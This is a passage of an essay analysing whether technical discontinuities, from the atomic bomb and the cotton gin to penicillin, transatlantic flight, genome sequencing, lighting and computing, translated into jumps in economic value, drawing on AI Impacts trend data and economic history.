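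The best way to choose a metric is to fix it in advance, according to what the buyers want. This is possible for the atomic bomb because the MAUD Committee recorded its reasons for wanting one in 1941, four years before anyone had a bomb. The committee expected the new explosive to be considerably cheaper than ordinary ones for the energy released and the damage done, but it considered the concentrated destruction, the effect on morale and the saving in air effort more important.

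One bomber did the work of 125 at Nagasaki and of 220 at Hiroshima. Even if air forces had been reducing the number of aircraft they needed per target by 10% every year, this saving would have taken them more than 40 years. The committee was wrong about the cost of the damage for the first bombs, if they cost $25 million each, but it was right within a few years. The technical jump therefore immediately saved air effort, which the buyers had said they wanted, but it lowered the cost of the damage only after factories had learned to make bombs in quantity.

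Buyers' needs can also change. By 1964 the main purpose of the American arsenal was to deter a Soviet attack, and McNamara's staff calculated that 400 equivalent megatons would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. The United States already had 17,000, so another tenfold fall in the price of a megaton would have been worth very little to it.

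## Cotton gins, printing, penicillin, ships and aircraft

The atomic bomb had a single buyer, who cared little about the price. Planters, readers, patients and travellers had to decide whether a new technology was worth their own money and trouble, so their choices are evidence of its value even where no record of costs over time survives.

### The cotton gin

Before 1793, American planters cleaned cotton with roller gins, which drew the fibre between two rollers too close together for the seeds to pass. Most used the foot gin, which a skilled worker drove with a treadle. Eli Whitney's gin instead used rows of wire teeth on a turning cylinder to pull the cotton through slits too narrow for the seeds. Whitney estimated in his patent petition that the machine made a worker fifty times as productive. Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War* calls that an exaggeration,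 but adds that even a tenth of the claimed gain would have been significant.

AI Impacts puts the gin 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker per day. Output per worker seems to have been growing by about 4% a year by then, so the gin was only about 1.5 to 2.7 times as productive as the trend would have predicted. This is far below fifty partly because the trend follows the best machines, not the most common ones. In 1788 Joseph Eve had introduced a roller gin that fed itself, which appears in the data as a jump of more than a thousand years, although missing records may explain much of that. Eve's gin was expensive and finicky, and it needed a windmill or water wheel and a building strong enough to withstand its vibrations, so most planters kept their foot gins.

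For these planters, switching to Whitney's machine was a bigger improvement than you would expect from the trend in record output. Most plantations had one within five years, and so many mechanics copied the design that gin-making became a profession. This rapid adoption and copying is the best evidence that the jump in performance carried over into economic value.

The main evidence against a large jump in value is the poorer quality of the fibre. The teeth of Whitney's gin tore fibres that rollers would have left whole, which made the cotton harder to spin, and merchants complained. A better gin lowers the cost of one step, but a discount for torn fibre applies to the whole crop. Suppose ginning makes up a fifth of the cost of cleaned cotton, and a new gin cuts the cost of ginning to a third. The total cost falls by 13%, so the planter gains nothing if spinners pay 13% less for the cotton.

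Foot gins remained in use until the mid-1860s, which suggests that the new machine was not worth its price to some growers. The type of cotton they grew may explain part of this. Long-staple cotton, grown only in limited areas along the Carolina coast, has smooth seeds that come away easily. Short-staple cotton, grown across much of the South, has fuzzy seeds that cling to the fibre, so its growers had more to gain from a powerful gin. Spinners learned to handle the torn fibre, and gin makers replaced the wire teeth with more durable circular saws, so the value of Whitney's design probably kept growing for years after planters first bought it.

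National output shows no jump either. AI Impacts found that American cotton production was already growing rapidly before 1793 and continued on a similar path afterwards. The production figures begin only in 1790, but earlier export figures look roughly continuous with them if one ignores an unusually low figure for 1790. Commonplace attributes the growth to demand from Britain's mechanized textile mills. The United States was already Britain's largest supplier by 1802, which it argues was too early for Whitney's gin to have had much effect. That argument is hard to reconcile with the evidence that most plantations owned one by about 1799.

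Steady growth in the cotton crop is also weaker evidence against a jump in value than it seems, because the old methods might not have kept up as the crop grew. In that case, the new gin could have been very valuable even though growth did not speed up. Planters bought it quickly, which still suggests a moderate jump in value for many of them. But it tore the fibre, and foot gins stayed in use, so a large jump across the whole industry is unlikely.

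These comparisons include only the planter's costs and leave out the harm that the expansion of cotton did to the enslaved people who grew and cleaned it.

### Printing and the price of books

In January 1484, the Ripoli press in Florence signed a contract to print 1,025 copies of Plato's works, according to History of Information. The press charged three florins to print all the copies of each *quinterno*, a section of five folded sheets. A scribe might have charged one florin to copy the same section once. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* divides 1,025 by three to estimate that the press made each copy 341 times cheaper.

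The three florins paid only for "setting up and printing", so the ratio compares the labour of making copies, not the cost of finished books. The ratio also depends on a large print run, because setting the type costs the same for ten copies as for a thousand. Average runs probably rose from about 100 copies in the 1450s to about 500 by 1500. But even if the Ripoli press had charged the full three florins for 200 copies, each would have cost 1/67 as much as a scribe's copy.

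The scribe's fee is also uncertain. Ross King, in *Goatskin, Tree Bark, and One Expensive Scribe*, puts the average in fifteenth-century Florence at 30 to 40 soldi for a section of ten leaves. King's other figures imply about 83 soldi to the florin, so his average is less than half the fee the estimate assumes. With King's fees, the ratio for the Plato edition would be about 120 to 160.

Printing saved the scribe's labour, but a printed book still needed parchment or paper. Parchment for one section cost up to ten soldi, while the Ripoli charge works out at about a quarter of a soldo per copy. If the press had used parchment, the material would have cost up to forty times as much as the printing. Printers mostly used paper, which was cheaper, but Pulp, a paper maker's magazine, reports that paper became their largest expense. The copy of the Plato at The Morgan Library & Museum has 566 leaves,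 or 283 sheets of paper, so the whole edition needed about 290,000 sheets.

This is why book prices fell much less than the cost of copying. One series of real book prices in the Netherlands shows a fall of about fivefold between 1460 and 1550, most of which had happened by about 1485. If copying had made up 80% of the price and became 341 times cheaper, the cost-share formula gives

new price / old price = 0.2 + 0.8/341 = 0.202,

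which is a 4.9-fold fall. The result depends heavily on the share that went on copying and hardly at all on how cheap the press made it:

| Copying as a share of the old price | Fall in price if copying became 67 times cheaper | Fall in price if copying became 341 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2.9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 72% | 3.4-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 80% | 4.7-fold | 4.9-fold |
| 90% | 8.8-fold | 9.7-fold |

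The 80% comes from working backwards from the Dutch prices, so the close match doesn't confirm the formula. Direct evidence suggests a slightly lower share. King says the scribe's pay was up to two-thirds of the cost of a manuscript. Roger Pearse's *The cost of copying books by hand* reproduces a bill that a manuscript's owner wrote down in 1425. The English translation beside it wrongly renders the Italian lire as books, but in the Latin the scribe receives 12 lire out of about 16.7, or 72%. With these shares, the formula predicts that prices would fall by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Cheaper materials or plainer books could account for the rest of the Dutch decline.

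The calculation also mixes Florentine costs with Dutch prices, and prices include the seller's profit. Hellinga warns that the Dutch evidence from this period is mainly notes that buyers wrote in their copies and scattered archival records, which are hard to relate to the cost of living. Still, the formula explains how a several-hundredfold technical gain could lower prices less than tenfold.

Other data suggest that prices fell more gradually. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, writing for LSE, found that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or by 1.7% after adjusting for content and physical features such as illustrations. At 1.7% a year, prices fall 5.6-fold in a hundred years. That is about the same total fall as in the Netherlands, but it looks like a change in the rate of decline rather than a jump. Dittmar and Seabold say that printing did not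 bring a once-and-for-all decline.

A lack of competition may explain why the savings from the printing press took so long to reach readers. Trading books between cities was very expensive, so many cities had a printer with a local monopoly. When another firm entered a city, prices there fell by 25%, as much as they fell in 17 years on the adjusted trend.

Another invention had made books much cheaper before printing did. In an English price series, book prices fell about as steeply around 1350 as they did after printing, and the economist Timothy Irwin attributes the earlier fall to the spread of paper-making. Printing looks like a discontinuity at many plausible past rates of progress if the trend starts after paper arrived, but there is no clear discontinuity if the trend also includes the years before paper. The series has only 32 price quotes from before 1450, too few to settle which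 comparison is better.

The change in book production is clearer, with output doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, although the early figures are shaky. The historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who compiled the estimates, found that the number of universities, the number of monasteries and the size of towns together explain almost 60% of the variation in medieval book production per person. After printing, the market mattered much more. Cheaper books made learning to read more worthwhile, and the larger market let printers produce in bulk and lower their prices again. Even if the first fall in price was modest, this feedback could keep adding value for centuries.

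### Penicillin

Penicillin cured infections that had often killed people, and treating syphilis was an important early use. But AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in American syphilis deaths. The largest departure from the trend was five years, in about 1940, before penicillin was widely available. In June 1942 the country still had only enough American-made penicillin for ten patients. A national syphilis campaign that began in 1938 may have contributed to the earlier fall, but AI Impacts found the timing strange and suspected that it had misunderstood something.

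Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, also without a substantial jump. This series starts only in 1941, so it provides little evidence about the trend before penicillin.

Penicillin did not have a clearly higher cure rate for syphilis than the treatment it replaced. Doctors reported that arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of patients who completed the course, while early results with penicillin were about 85%. But the older treatment took about a year of injections and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin treatment took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it.

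The difference is large if we count everyone who starts treatment. A 90% cure rate among the quarter who finish means that only 23% of all patients are cured. If nearly all patients finish a course of penicillin and 85% are cured, that is almost four times as many. This comparison is rough because the two cure rates may not use the same test, but it shows how value can jump more than a standard measure of performance. The cure rate among patients who finish treatment does not reflect the reasons others stop.

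AI Impacts' older page *Penicillin and syphilis* estimated that such a fourfold gain might be worth at least thirty years of progress, if treatment had improved little since the arsenic drug Salvarsan appeared in 1910. A thirty-year jump would be moderate, so this is compatible with the later study's guess that the full cost of treatment had no *large* discontinuity. Salvarsan had itself been a huge improvement on mercury, which was often deadly.

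At first, there was enough penicillin for very few patients. American production was 21 billion units in 1943, 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet. The first syphilis patients treated with penicillin, in 1943, received 1.2 million units each. At that dose, the entire output for 1943 would have treated 17,500 people, even if doctors had used it for nothing else, while the output for 1945 would have treated almost six million. Production rose abruptly, but most of it went to the armed forces at first, and deaths from a slow disease like syphilis would have taken time to fall.

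The price fell almost as fast. USDA's *Penicillin* gives $20 a dose in July 1943 and $0.55 three years later, a 36-fold fall, or about 70% a year. Henry Welch, in *Certification of Antibiotics*, who ran the US government's testing of these drugs, reports that the Army at first paid as much as $20 for 100,000 units and by late 1955 paid 5 cents for 300,000. If a "dose" in the first set of figures also means 100,000 units, the drug for one of the original syphilis treatments cost:

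| Date | Price of 1.2 million units |
|---|---|
| 1943 | $240 |
| 1946 | $6.60 |
| 1955 | $0.20 |

Popular Science's *In 1928, the discovery of ‘mold juice’ would go on to save* puts the 1943 price at more than $4,000 in 2024 dollars. Judged by its first price, penicillin would have seemed an extraordinary drug for a few patients.

Part of the later fall in price came from competition. Welch notes that during the war American manufacturers sold everything they could make and had no reason to compete. Competition became intense from 1951. Between 1951 and 1953 annual production rose from 636,000 to 756,000 pounds, while its value fell from $137 million to $58 million, so the price per pound dropped by 64%. Measured by manufacturers' sales, penicillin's importance would have appeared to fall by more than half even as production grew.

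### The Great Eastern

The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in ship size, and being so far ahead hurt it commercially. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry emigrants to the Far East, but Grace reports that there was never enough traffic on that route. The owners put it on the Atlantic instead, where it competed with faster ships. They never filled its holds, and in 1864, after years of losses, they sold it.

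Size can make a ship cheaper to run per ton, but only if there is enough cargo, so the largest ship in the world needs an unusually large market to break even. A ship with six times the capacity of its rivals and four times the sailing cost would carry each ton for a third less when all the ships are full. If it were less than two-thirds full, it would cost more per ton than a full rival.

A very large ship also needs ports and shipyards big enough for it. After a rock tore an 83-foot hole in the Great Eastern's outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was big enough for the repair. A somewhat smaller ship could have used existing docks, so the last part of the increase in size added a cost instead of saving money.

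The ship finally proved useful when its new owners used it to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable, which was about twice as heavy as the first. Grace found no sign that anyone had planned this use when the ship was built. Its capacity had some value only once there was a single cargo large enough to need it.

### Crossing the Atlantic by air

In June 1919 the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of the trend in the speed of passenger crossings.

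This figure appears to assume that ships were gaining a constant 0.2 knots or so a year. Korzekwa notes that the speed of steamships across the Atlantic doubled in about 50 years. If that growth had continued exponentially, a fourfold gain would have taken a century. The last liner record in the data is from 1909, so the flight was about 90 years ahead of the exponential trend. The jump is impressive under either assumption, but it is a large discontinuity only if the trend was linear.

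Aircraft had been gaining speed since the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 and did not suddenly become four times as fast as ships, but none had been able to fly far enough to set a transatlantic record. Grace compares the Wrights' machine, with a top speed of about 30 mph, to the fastest liner of 1909, which averaged about the same. If the Wrights could have kept up that speed across the Atlantic in 1903, they would have been only six years ahead of the trend.

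Going from 30 mph in 1903 to 122 mph (106 knots) in 1919 takes growth of about 9% a year, so a year of progress in aircraft equalled roughly six years of progress in steamships. If aircraft had always had enough range, they would have broken the Atlantic record repeatedly from 1903, without the record necessarily jumping ten years ahead in any one year. Instead, sixteen years of gains entered the record at once, when aircraft could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping.

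People can sometimes predict this kind of jump. An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel very fast to cross an ocean. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing would require a speed of about 7,000 knots, many times that of any aircraft at the time, so the first missile to cross would have to break the speed record by a huge margin. In the 1950s, someone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have forecast the jump.

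Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route across the Atlantic and crash-landed at the end of it. Travellers had to wait years for a service they could use. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* dates the first transatlantic services by propeller planes and flying boats to the mid-1930s, more than fifteen years after Alcock and Brown's flight. Regular flights by pressurized aircraft such as the Lockheed Constellation began in 1945, taking about 11 hours with two stops.

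The Constellation was 25 years ahead of the speed trend in AI Impacts' data. By that measure its jump was far smaller than the 1919 jump, but passengers could buy seats on it. Without a series of fares and travel times, we can't tell whether the full cost of a crossing, including passengers' time, also fell abruptly.

Concorde was fast and had paying passengers, but it failed commercially. Its 1973 Atlantic crossing at 1,035 knots was 19 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts found no records for the previous fifteen years, but calculated that a plausible missing record would still leave a jump of about twenty years. In 1996 Concorde flew from New York to London in under three hours. Nautilus' *When Passenger Planes Surpassed the Speed of Sound* (2026) calls it the only successful supersonic airliner so far, though only its engineering succeeded. Airlines retired the last Concordes in 2003,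 and passenger crossings have been slower since.

Concorde's high speed made it expensive to operate and limited where it could fly. MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85* attributes its retirement to heavy fuel use, high maintenance costs, limits on routes and falling demand after a fatal crash in 2000. The limits on routes came from the sonic boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, before Concorde had carried a paying passenger, according to Aero Corner's *How fast did Concorde fly*. For 17 months the airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas below the speed of sound, so its passengers did not benefit from the aircraft's supersonic speed.

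Even over the ocean, doubling the speed of the aircraft did not halve the journey time. If an ordinary flight takes seven hours, and getting to the airport, waiting and reaching the final destination take another four, cutting the flight to three and a half hours shortens the journey from 11 hours to seven and a half, or by 32%.

Airlines have since chosen to fly more slowly to save fuel. Modern airliners cruise slightly more slowly than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, according to MiGFlug. *Why your flight could take longer in the future* (Michele Robson, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge study which found that flying about 15% slower would cut fuel use by 5 to 7% and add around 50 minutes to a transatlantic flight. Passengers want to arrive sooner, but they also pay for fuel, so a faster aircraft can be a worse product.

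Ship records provide some support for the idea that progress comes in small steps on measures people care about. From 1841 to 1909, when liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular Atlantic crossing, only one record was ten or more years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts suggests that the larger jumps in the age of aircraft partly reflect less interest in the Atlantic record. This is weak evidence, because the several new kinds of engine and airframe in the later period could also explain the jumps.

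### Why first versions are usually poor

Korzekwa observes that first versions are almost always of little practical use, and Alcock and Brown's crash landing fits this pattern. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

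Korzekwa's explanation is that engineers can improve only a few properties at a time, often at the expense of others. A team converting a bomber to cross the Atlantic had to put range above almost everything else, including the ability to carry bombs. A team that also insisted on comfort or payload would probably not have been first. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while competitors were working on designs that were more clearly useful but much harder to get right.

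If this is right, a technical record is especially likely to overstate value when it is first set, because those who set it sacrificed properties it doesn't measure. How soon the value follows depends on how long it takes to fix those properties. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months, while the transatlantic aeroplane took more than fifteen years to attract regular trade. Whitney's cotton gin fits this pattern less well because planters rushed to buy gins, although many of those they bought were improved copies.

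The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little nuclear material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before their first test. One reader objected that physics was enough to explain this, because even a crude nuclear bomb is devastating. Korzekwa answered that a crude device might have been too large and heavy for an aircraft to carry, which would have made it much less useful.

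Critics also questioned the choice of examples. Most came from AI Impacts' search for discontinuities, which favours inventions with a dramatic first demonstration. Computers, guns and mobile phones developed more gradually and may not have had a clear first version. Korzekwa largely accepted the criticism, but pointed out that some of the examples, including penicillin, had turned out not to be discontinuities. Korzekwa had already estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the post's four patterns was mostly wrong.

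Deciding which machine came first is also difficult, and someone can usually make the pattern fit by choosing an earlier, cruder ancestor. The steam engine, for example, might begin with the pumps of the eighteenth century or with the far less useful devices of antiquity.

The selection matters even more for Korzekwa's second pattern, that technologies tend to improve quickly after their first version. Korzekwa left out inventions that have not yet been useful outside research, as well as records set mainly because someone decided to build something big. These exclusions remove many cases in which a poor start led nowhere. The *Great Eastern* was such a case, and Concorde has had no faster successor in passenger service.

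A poor first version is therefore a weak reason to expect rapid improvement. It matters more whether engineers can fix its faults without giving up the performance that set the record. The aeroplane of 1919 needed more range, more room and a safer landing, and later designs provided all of these while flying faster. Concorde's sonic boom and much of its fuel consumption, by contrast, came from its speed.

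## Technologies whose cost was tracked for decades

Only a handful of prices survive for cotton gins, printing and penicillin. The cost records for genome sequencing, lighting and computing are much longer or more detailed, so they should show any jump in cost-effectiveness. The best counterexamples to Grace's conjecture that metrics people care about improve smoothly are computing, whose cost departed from its earlier trend in the 1940s, and genome sequencing, whose cost departed from a much steeper trend in 2008.

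### Genome sequencing

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, about three billion letters long in humans. In Sanger sequencing, the older way to read it, a laboratory copies a stretch of DNA many times, stops the copies at different letters, and sorts them by length to work out the order of the letters. Each reading covers 500 to 600 letters. The machines that replaced this method read only 75 to 150 letters per fragment, but they read millions of fragments in parallel.

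Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, or about 35% a year. All the figures for that period are for Sanger sequencing, while those from January 2008 onward are all for the new machines. The table compares the later costs with the Sanger trend, using the size formula for exponential trends. A megabase is a million letters of raw sequence.

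| Date | Cost per genome | Years ahead, cost per genome | Years ahead, cost per megabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2008 | $3,063,820 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| October 2008 | $342,502 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| October 2009 | $70,333 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| May 2022 | $562 | 7.6 | 11.4 |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell 21-fold in one year. By the random-walk test, that is about 13 standard deviations from the trend of the previous six years, so it was certainly not noise. Yet it put sequencing only six years ahead of that trend, because Sanger sequencing had been getting cheaper so quickly. If the cost had been falling by 10% a year, as it did for solar modules, the same drop would have put sequencing 28 years ahead.

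The two right-hand columns differ because short fragments are harder to piece together. NHGRI assumes that laboratories read each letter six times on average with Sanger sequencing and 30 times with most of the new machines. The fivefold increase reduces the jump by nearly four years, so part of the gain in raw output did not reach the people who wanted a genome.

Some of the suddenness arose because NHGRI replaced one technology with another in its figures between two quarterly reports. But the centres' output also rose quickly. According to the production figures in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, the centres produced three times as much sequence in the quarter ending in January 2008 as in the quarter before. By October they were producing 52 times as much as a year earlier.

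The drop in 2008 began a four-year period in which the cost of sequencing a genome fell by an average of 82% a year. By the end of that period, in October 2011, a genome cost what the Sanger trend would have predicted for late 2023. After that, the cost fell by about 22% a year, more slowly than in the Sanger era, and the lead over the old trend shrank.

The largest fall in a single quarter came in 2015, when the cost dropped threefold. The chemistry hardly changed, but the centres began running many instruments side by side. Costs had been falling by only 16% a year since October 2011, so the drop equalled about six years of progress at that rate. If the trend is measured from April 2012 instead, it equalled almost ten years. Measured this way, a threefold fall after a period of slow progress can be as large a jump as a 21-fold fall after a period of fast progress.

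NHGRI's cost per megabase includes labour, chemicals, instruments, overheads and initial data processing. It excludes quality control, developing new methods, managing individual projects, computing equipment and nearly all later analysis, including finding and interpreting differences between genomes. Multiplying the cost per megabase by the centres' output suggests that the included activities, where the improvement occurred, fell from about half of the centres' $124 million budget in 2007 to about a fifth of a similar budget in 2008.

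The cost of sequencing a genome fell 14-fold between October 2011 and May 2022. If interpreting the genome had cost $5,000 throughout (an invented figure), the combined cost of sequencing and interpretation would have fallen only 2.3-fold.

It is harder to say whether the value of medical results jumped. Cancer research used 82% of the centres' output by the third quarter of 2009. Research on other human diseases used almost none of it early that year and did not use more than half until late 2012. These projects produced research data, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that standards for clinical data are considerably higher. Comparing a tumour with a patient's healthy tissue can require reading each letter of DNA more than 90 times. Wetterstrand and LoTempio also cite a 2020 Economist article titled "Genomics Took a Long Time to Fulfil Its Promise". This evidence suggests that medical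 benefits came years after the fall in cost, but it doesn't measure those benefits.

### Lighting

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus estimated what people paid for light itself, instead of for lamps and fuel, as far back as Babylonian times. A 60-watt bulb gives off 860 lumens, a measure of visible light, so it takes about 70 minutes to produce 1,000 lumen-hours. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reports Nordhaus's estimate that people who relied on open fires had to work 58 hours for that much light. According to AIER, an American economic research institute, it took more than six hours of work in Karl Marx's childhood and 1.1 hours when he was writing *Das Kapital*. Someone who earns $20 an hour and pays 12 cents per kilowatt-hour works a second and a half to pay for the electricity the bulb uses in those 70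 minutes.

Most of this progress is recent. The price of light in the United Kingdom fell nearly 12,000-fold between 1300 and 2000, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, found that it fell more than 3,000-fold after 1800. That leaves at most a fourfold fall over the previous five centuries. The price therefore fell about 0.3% a year before 1800 and about 4% a year afterwards.

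To see whether a particular lamp caused a jump, we can compare the price of its light with the price of the light it replaced. Fouquet (2011), in *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy*, gives figures for two of the most important changes:

| New light and old light | Price of energy, new relative to old | Efficiency, new relative to old | Price of light, new relative to old |
|---|---|---|---|
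| Gas and tallow candles, 1820s | 1.5 times | 2 times | 25% cheaper |
| Electricity and gas, 1900 | 25 times | 7 times | 3.6 times as expensive |
| Electricity and gas, 1930 | 5 times | 10 times | Half the price |

In 1900 the electric lamp was seven times as efficient as gas lighting, a jump equal to nearly 60 years of progress at the 3.5% a year that lighting efficiency averaged from 1800 to 1992. But electricity was so expensive that electric light cost more than gaslight, and people mainly used it in luxury homes, restaurants and theatres, where they valued the novelty. The technical jump lowered the price of light gradually. If the price of electric light relative to gaslight fell steadily after 1900, it fell by less than 7% a year, and electric light became cheaper than gaslight in about 1920.

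Gas is a less clear case. It made light 25% cheaper in the 1820s, about as much as a century of progress at the pace before 1800. That pace was so slow, though, that almost any improvement looks like a jump. The figures are also averages for a decade when gas was becoming cheaper, so its advantage may have been smaller when people first used it.

In a radio programme carried by WFDD, Nordhaus said that a day's work bought about five hours of light with kerosene, and the presenters gave a figure of ten minutes for Babylonian times. This 30-fold gain covers several thousand years, so it doesn't show how much cheaper kerosene was than the lamps people were using just before.

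Slow adoption can also hide a jump in Fouquet's series, which average over all the technologies in use. The price of steam power fell fourfold between 1850 and 1900, but the average price of power only halved, because many people still used horses. Fouquet advises readers to look at broad trends rather than year-to-year changes.

The argon flash of 1943 had even less effect on the price of light than the first electric lamps. It uses an explosive to send a shock wave through argon gas, which makes the gas glow brilliantly for an instant. The roughly 1,000-year jump that AI Impacts found was in light intensity, the light power per unit area, which is useful for photographing explosions but not for lighting a house. In Britain, the price of a million lumen-hours, in year-2000 pounds, fell from £250 in 1900 to £15 in 1950 and £2 in 2000. It fell by 5.5% a year in the first half of the century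 and 4% a year in the second, so the decline was slower after the jump in intensity.

### Computing

Before the Second World War, machines did not calculate much more cheaply than people. In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that a clerk with its adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk with a pencil. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five contests. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) describes both comparisons and estimates the speed of 253 devices and their cost per calculation, including the machine and its running costs.

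The inflation-adjusted cost of computing power fell by about 0.6% a year before 1945 and by 36% a year in the following decade. Nordhaus gives the second figure as 45% because he uses logarithmic rates. In a Chow test, the most likely date of the break was 1944, though it could not be clearly distinguished from neighbouring years.

A change of rate this large would produce a discontinuity in yearly data even if costs never dropped suddenly. One year of progress after the break would have taken 75 years at the old pace, and ten years of progress would have taken about 750. The old pace is uncertain, however. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, put the total gain in the century before the war at perhaps tenfold, or 2.3% a year. On that estimate, one year at the new pace would still have put computing nearly 19 years ahead of the old trend, and ten years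 would have put it about 190 years ahead.

The cost of calculation is the strongest counterexample to smooth progress in cost-effectiveness. Businesses, insurers, scientists and armies all wanted cheaper calculation, and inventors had worked on it for generations. Yet someone who extrapolated the cost trend in 1940 would have been wrong by a factor of at least 70 by the mid-1950s.

It is less clear whether costs also dropped suddenly when electronic machines arrived. Nordhaus fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of cost, a model that can change slope at a given date but cannot represent a sudden drop. Comparing the typical machines of each period is more informative. The median device of the 1940s was 94 times as powerful as the median device of 1900 to 1939, but the cost of computing power was only 3.6 times lower. The early machines were fast and expensive, like the first atomic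 bombs. Cost fell much more in the next decade, by over 30-fold, while power rose about 70-fold.

The records before 1945 are too poor to show whether the 3.6-fold fall was a jump. Nordhaus found only 12 early technologies with reasonably reliable figures for both price and performance, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. An error of that size equals more than 180 years of progress at 0.6% a year. The change in the rate of progress is much more certain because the new rate lasted for decades.

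The cost of computing began to fall faster again in about 1985, when the yearly decline went from 19% to 52%. This break is also highly statistically significant, but a year at the new pace cut costs only as much as about three and a half years at the old one, so yearly data would show no ten-year jump. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that costs were still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

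### Solar cells

Solar cells became important without any clear, sudden drop in cost. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954, when solar electricity was far too expensive for ordinary users. But solar cells suited satellites, because nobody could replace a flat battery in orbit. The American satellite Vanguard 1, launched in March 1958, carried a battery-powered radio transmitter and a solar-powered one. The battery-powered transmitter stopped within about three months, while the solar-powered one kept working until 1964.

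Solar cells were very valuable to that buyer from the start, even though their cost per watt was very high. Others began buying as the price fell. Farmer and Lafond found that the cost of solar modules fell 10% a year. At that rate, the cost falls 68-fold in 40 years without a jump in any single year.

The wait can be very long if some buyers will pay far more than others. Suppose a satellite owner would pay a thousand times as much for a watt of solar power as a power company would. If the price is just low enough for the satellite owner today and falls by 10% a year, the power company will start buying in 66 years. Solar power will then be only slightly cheaper than the alternative, as electric light was when it overtook gas. A cost series for the whole electricity supply would show almost no effect from solar power for decades, and then a faster decline.

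A technology that enters through a niche is less likely to cause a jump in the general cost trend, because its makers can sell it long before it is competitive for most people. It then improves publicly and in stages. Electronic computers also had a niche, in military and scientific work, but their costs fell so quickly that the whole process took years instead of decades.

### How a price index can hide a jump

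Most goods have no cost series like those for light or computing, and the obvious substitute is an official price index. When a new product replaces an old one in the index, statisticians often *link* the two. They find a month in which both are on sale, track the old product's price up to that month and the new product's price after it, and treat the difference in price between them as a difference in quality.

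Suppose an old lamp costs £10 and gives 100 units of light, while a new lamp costs £12 and gives 600. The price of 100 units has fallen from £10 to £2. If it had previously been falling by 4% a year, this drop equals 39 years of progress at that rate. A statistician who links the new lamp into a price index will treat it as 20% better because it costs 20% more, so the index will not move. If both lamps then become 5% cheaper, the index will fall by 5%.

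Linking would work if competition forced the old lamp down to £2 before the switch, since the index would then record that fall in price. But the makers of the old lamp may stop producing it, or customers may keep buying it at £10 because it fits the equipment they own. In those cases the index misses the jump, however good the data are. Linking a product in late causes another error, because much of the early fall in its price has already happened.

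A price index can miss most of the fall in a technology's price. Nordhaus compared the "true" price of light with a traditional price index and found that the index had overstated price growth since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. *The Price of Nails since 1700* gives the fall in Nordhaus's real price of light as about 3,400-fold, so an index with an error of that size would have shown a fall of only two- to fourfold.

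The size of this error doesn't prove there were hidden jumps. Spread over nearly two centuries, it is just under 4% a year, which could come from many small improvements that the index missed. But because the index missed a thousandfold improvement, it isn't evidence that prices changed smoothly either.

Computers are a partial exception, because US statisticians adjust their prices with a *hedonic* method. They estimate how much buyers pay for features such as memory or clock speed, and use those estimates to correct for changes in quality. The resulting index can show a jump in performance if it appears in a feature they measure. Even so, the official price of computers and related equipment fell by about 17% a year from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by about 40% a year. Over 35 years, that gap compounds to a factor of tens of thousands.

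Nordhaus does not attribute the whole gap to errors in the index. The official statistics cover whole computers, which do more than calculate. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. The rest paid for the drives, case, software, assembly and other components, which were getting cheaper more slowly.

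## Economic historians' estimates of what new technologies were worth

The long cost series show how cheap light and computing became, but not how much worse off people would have been without the new technology. Economic historians have estimated that loss directly for several famous inventions, mostly in one of two ways. Some calculate a social saving, which is the extra cost of doing the same work without the invention. Others use a natural experiment, in which people got a new technology at a time they could not choose or predict, and compare outcomes before and after.

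### What a social saving measures

The calculation needs only two costs and a quantity:

social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × units used after the invention.

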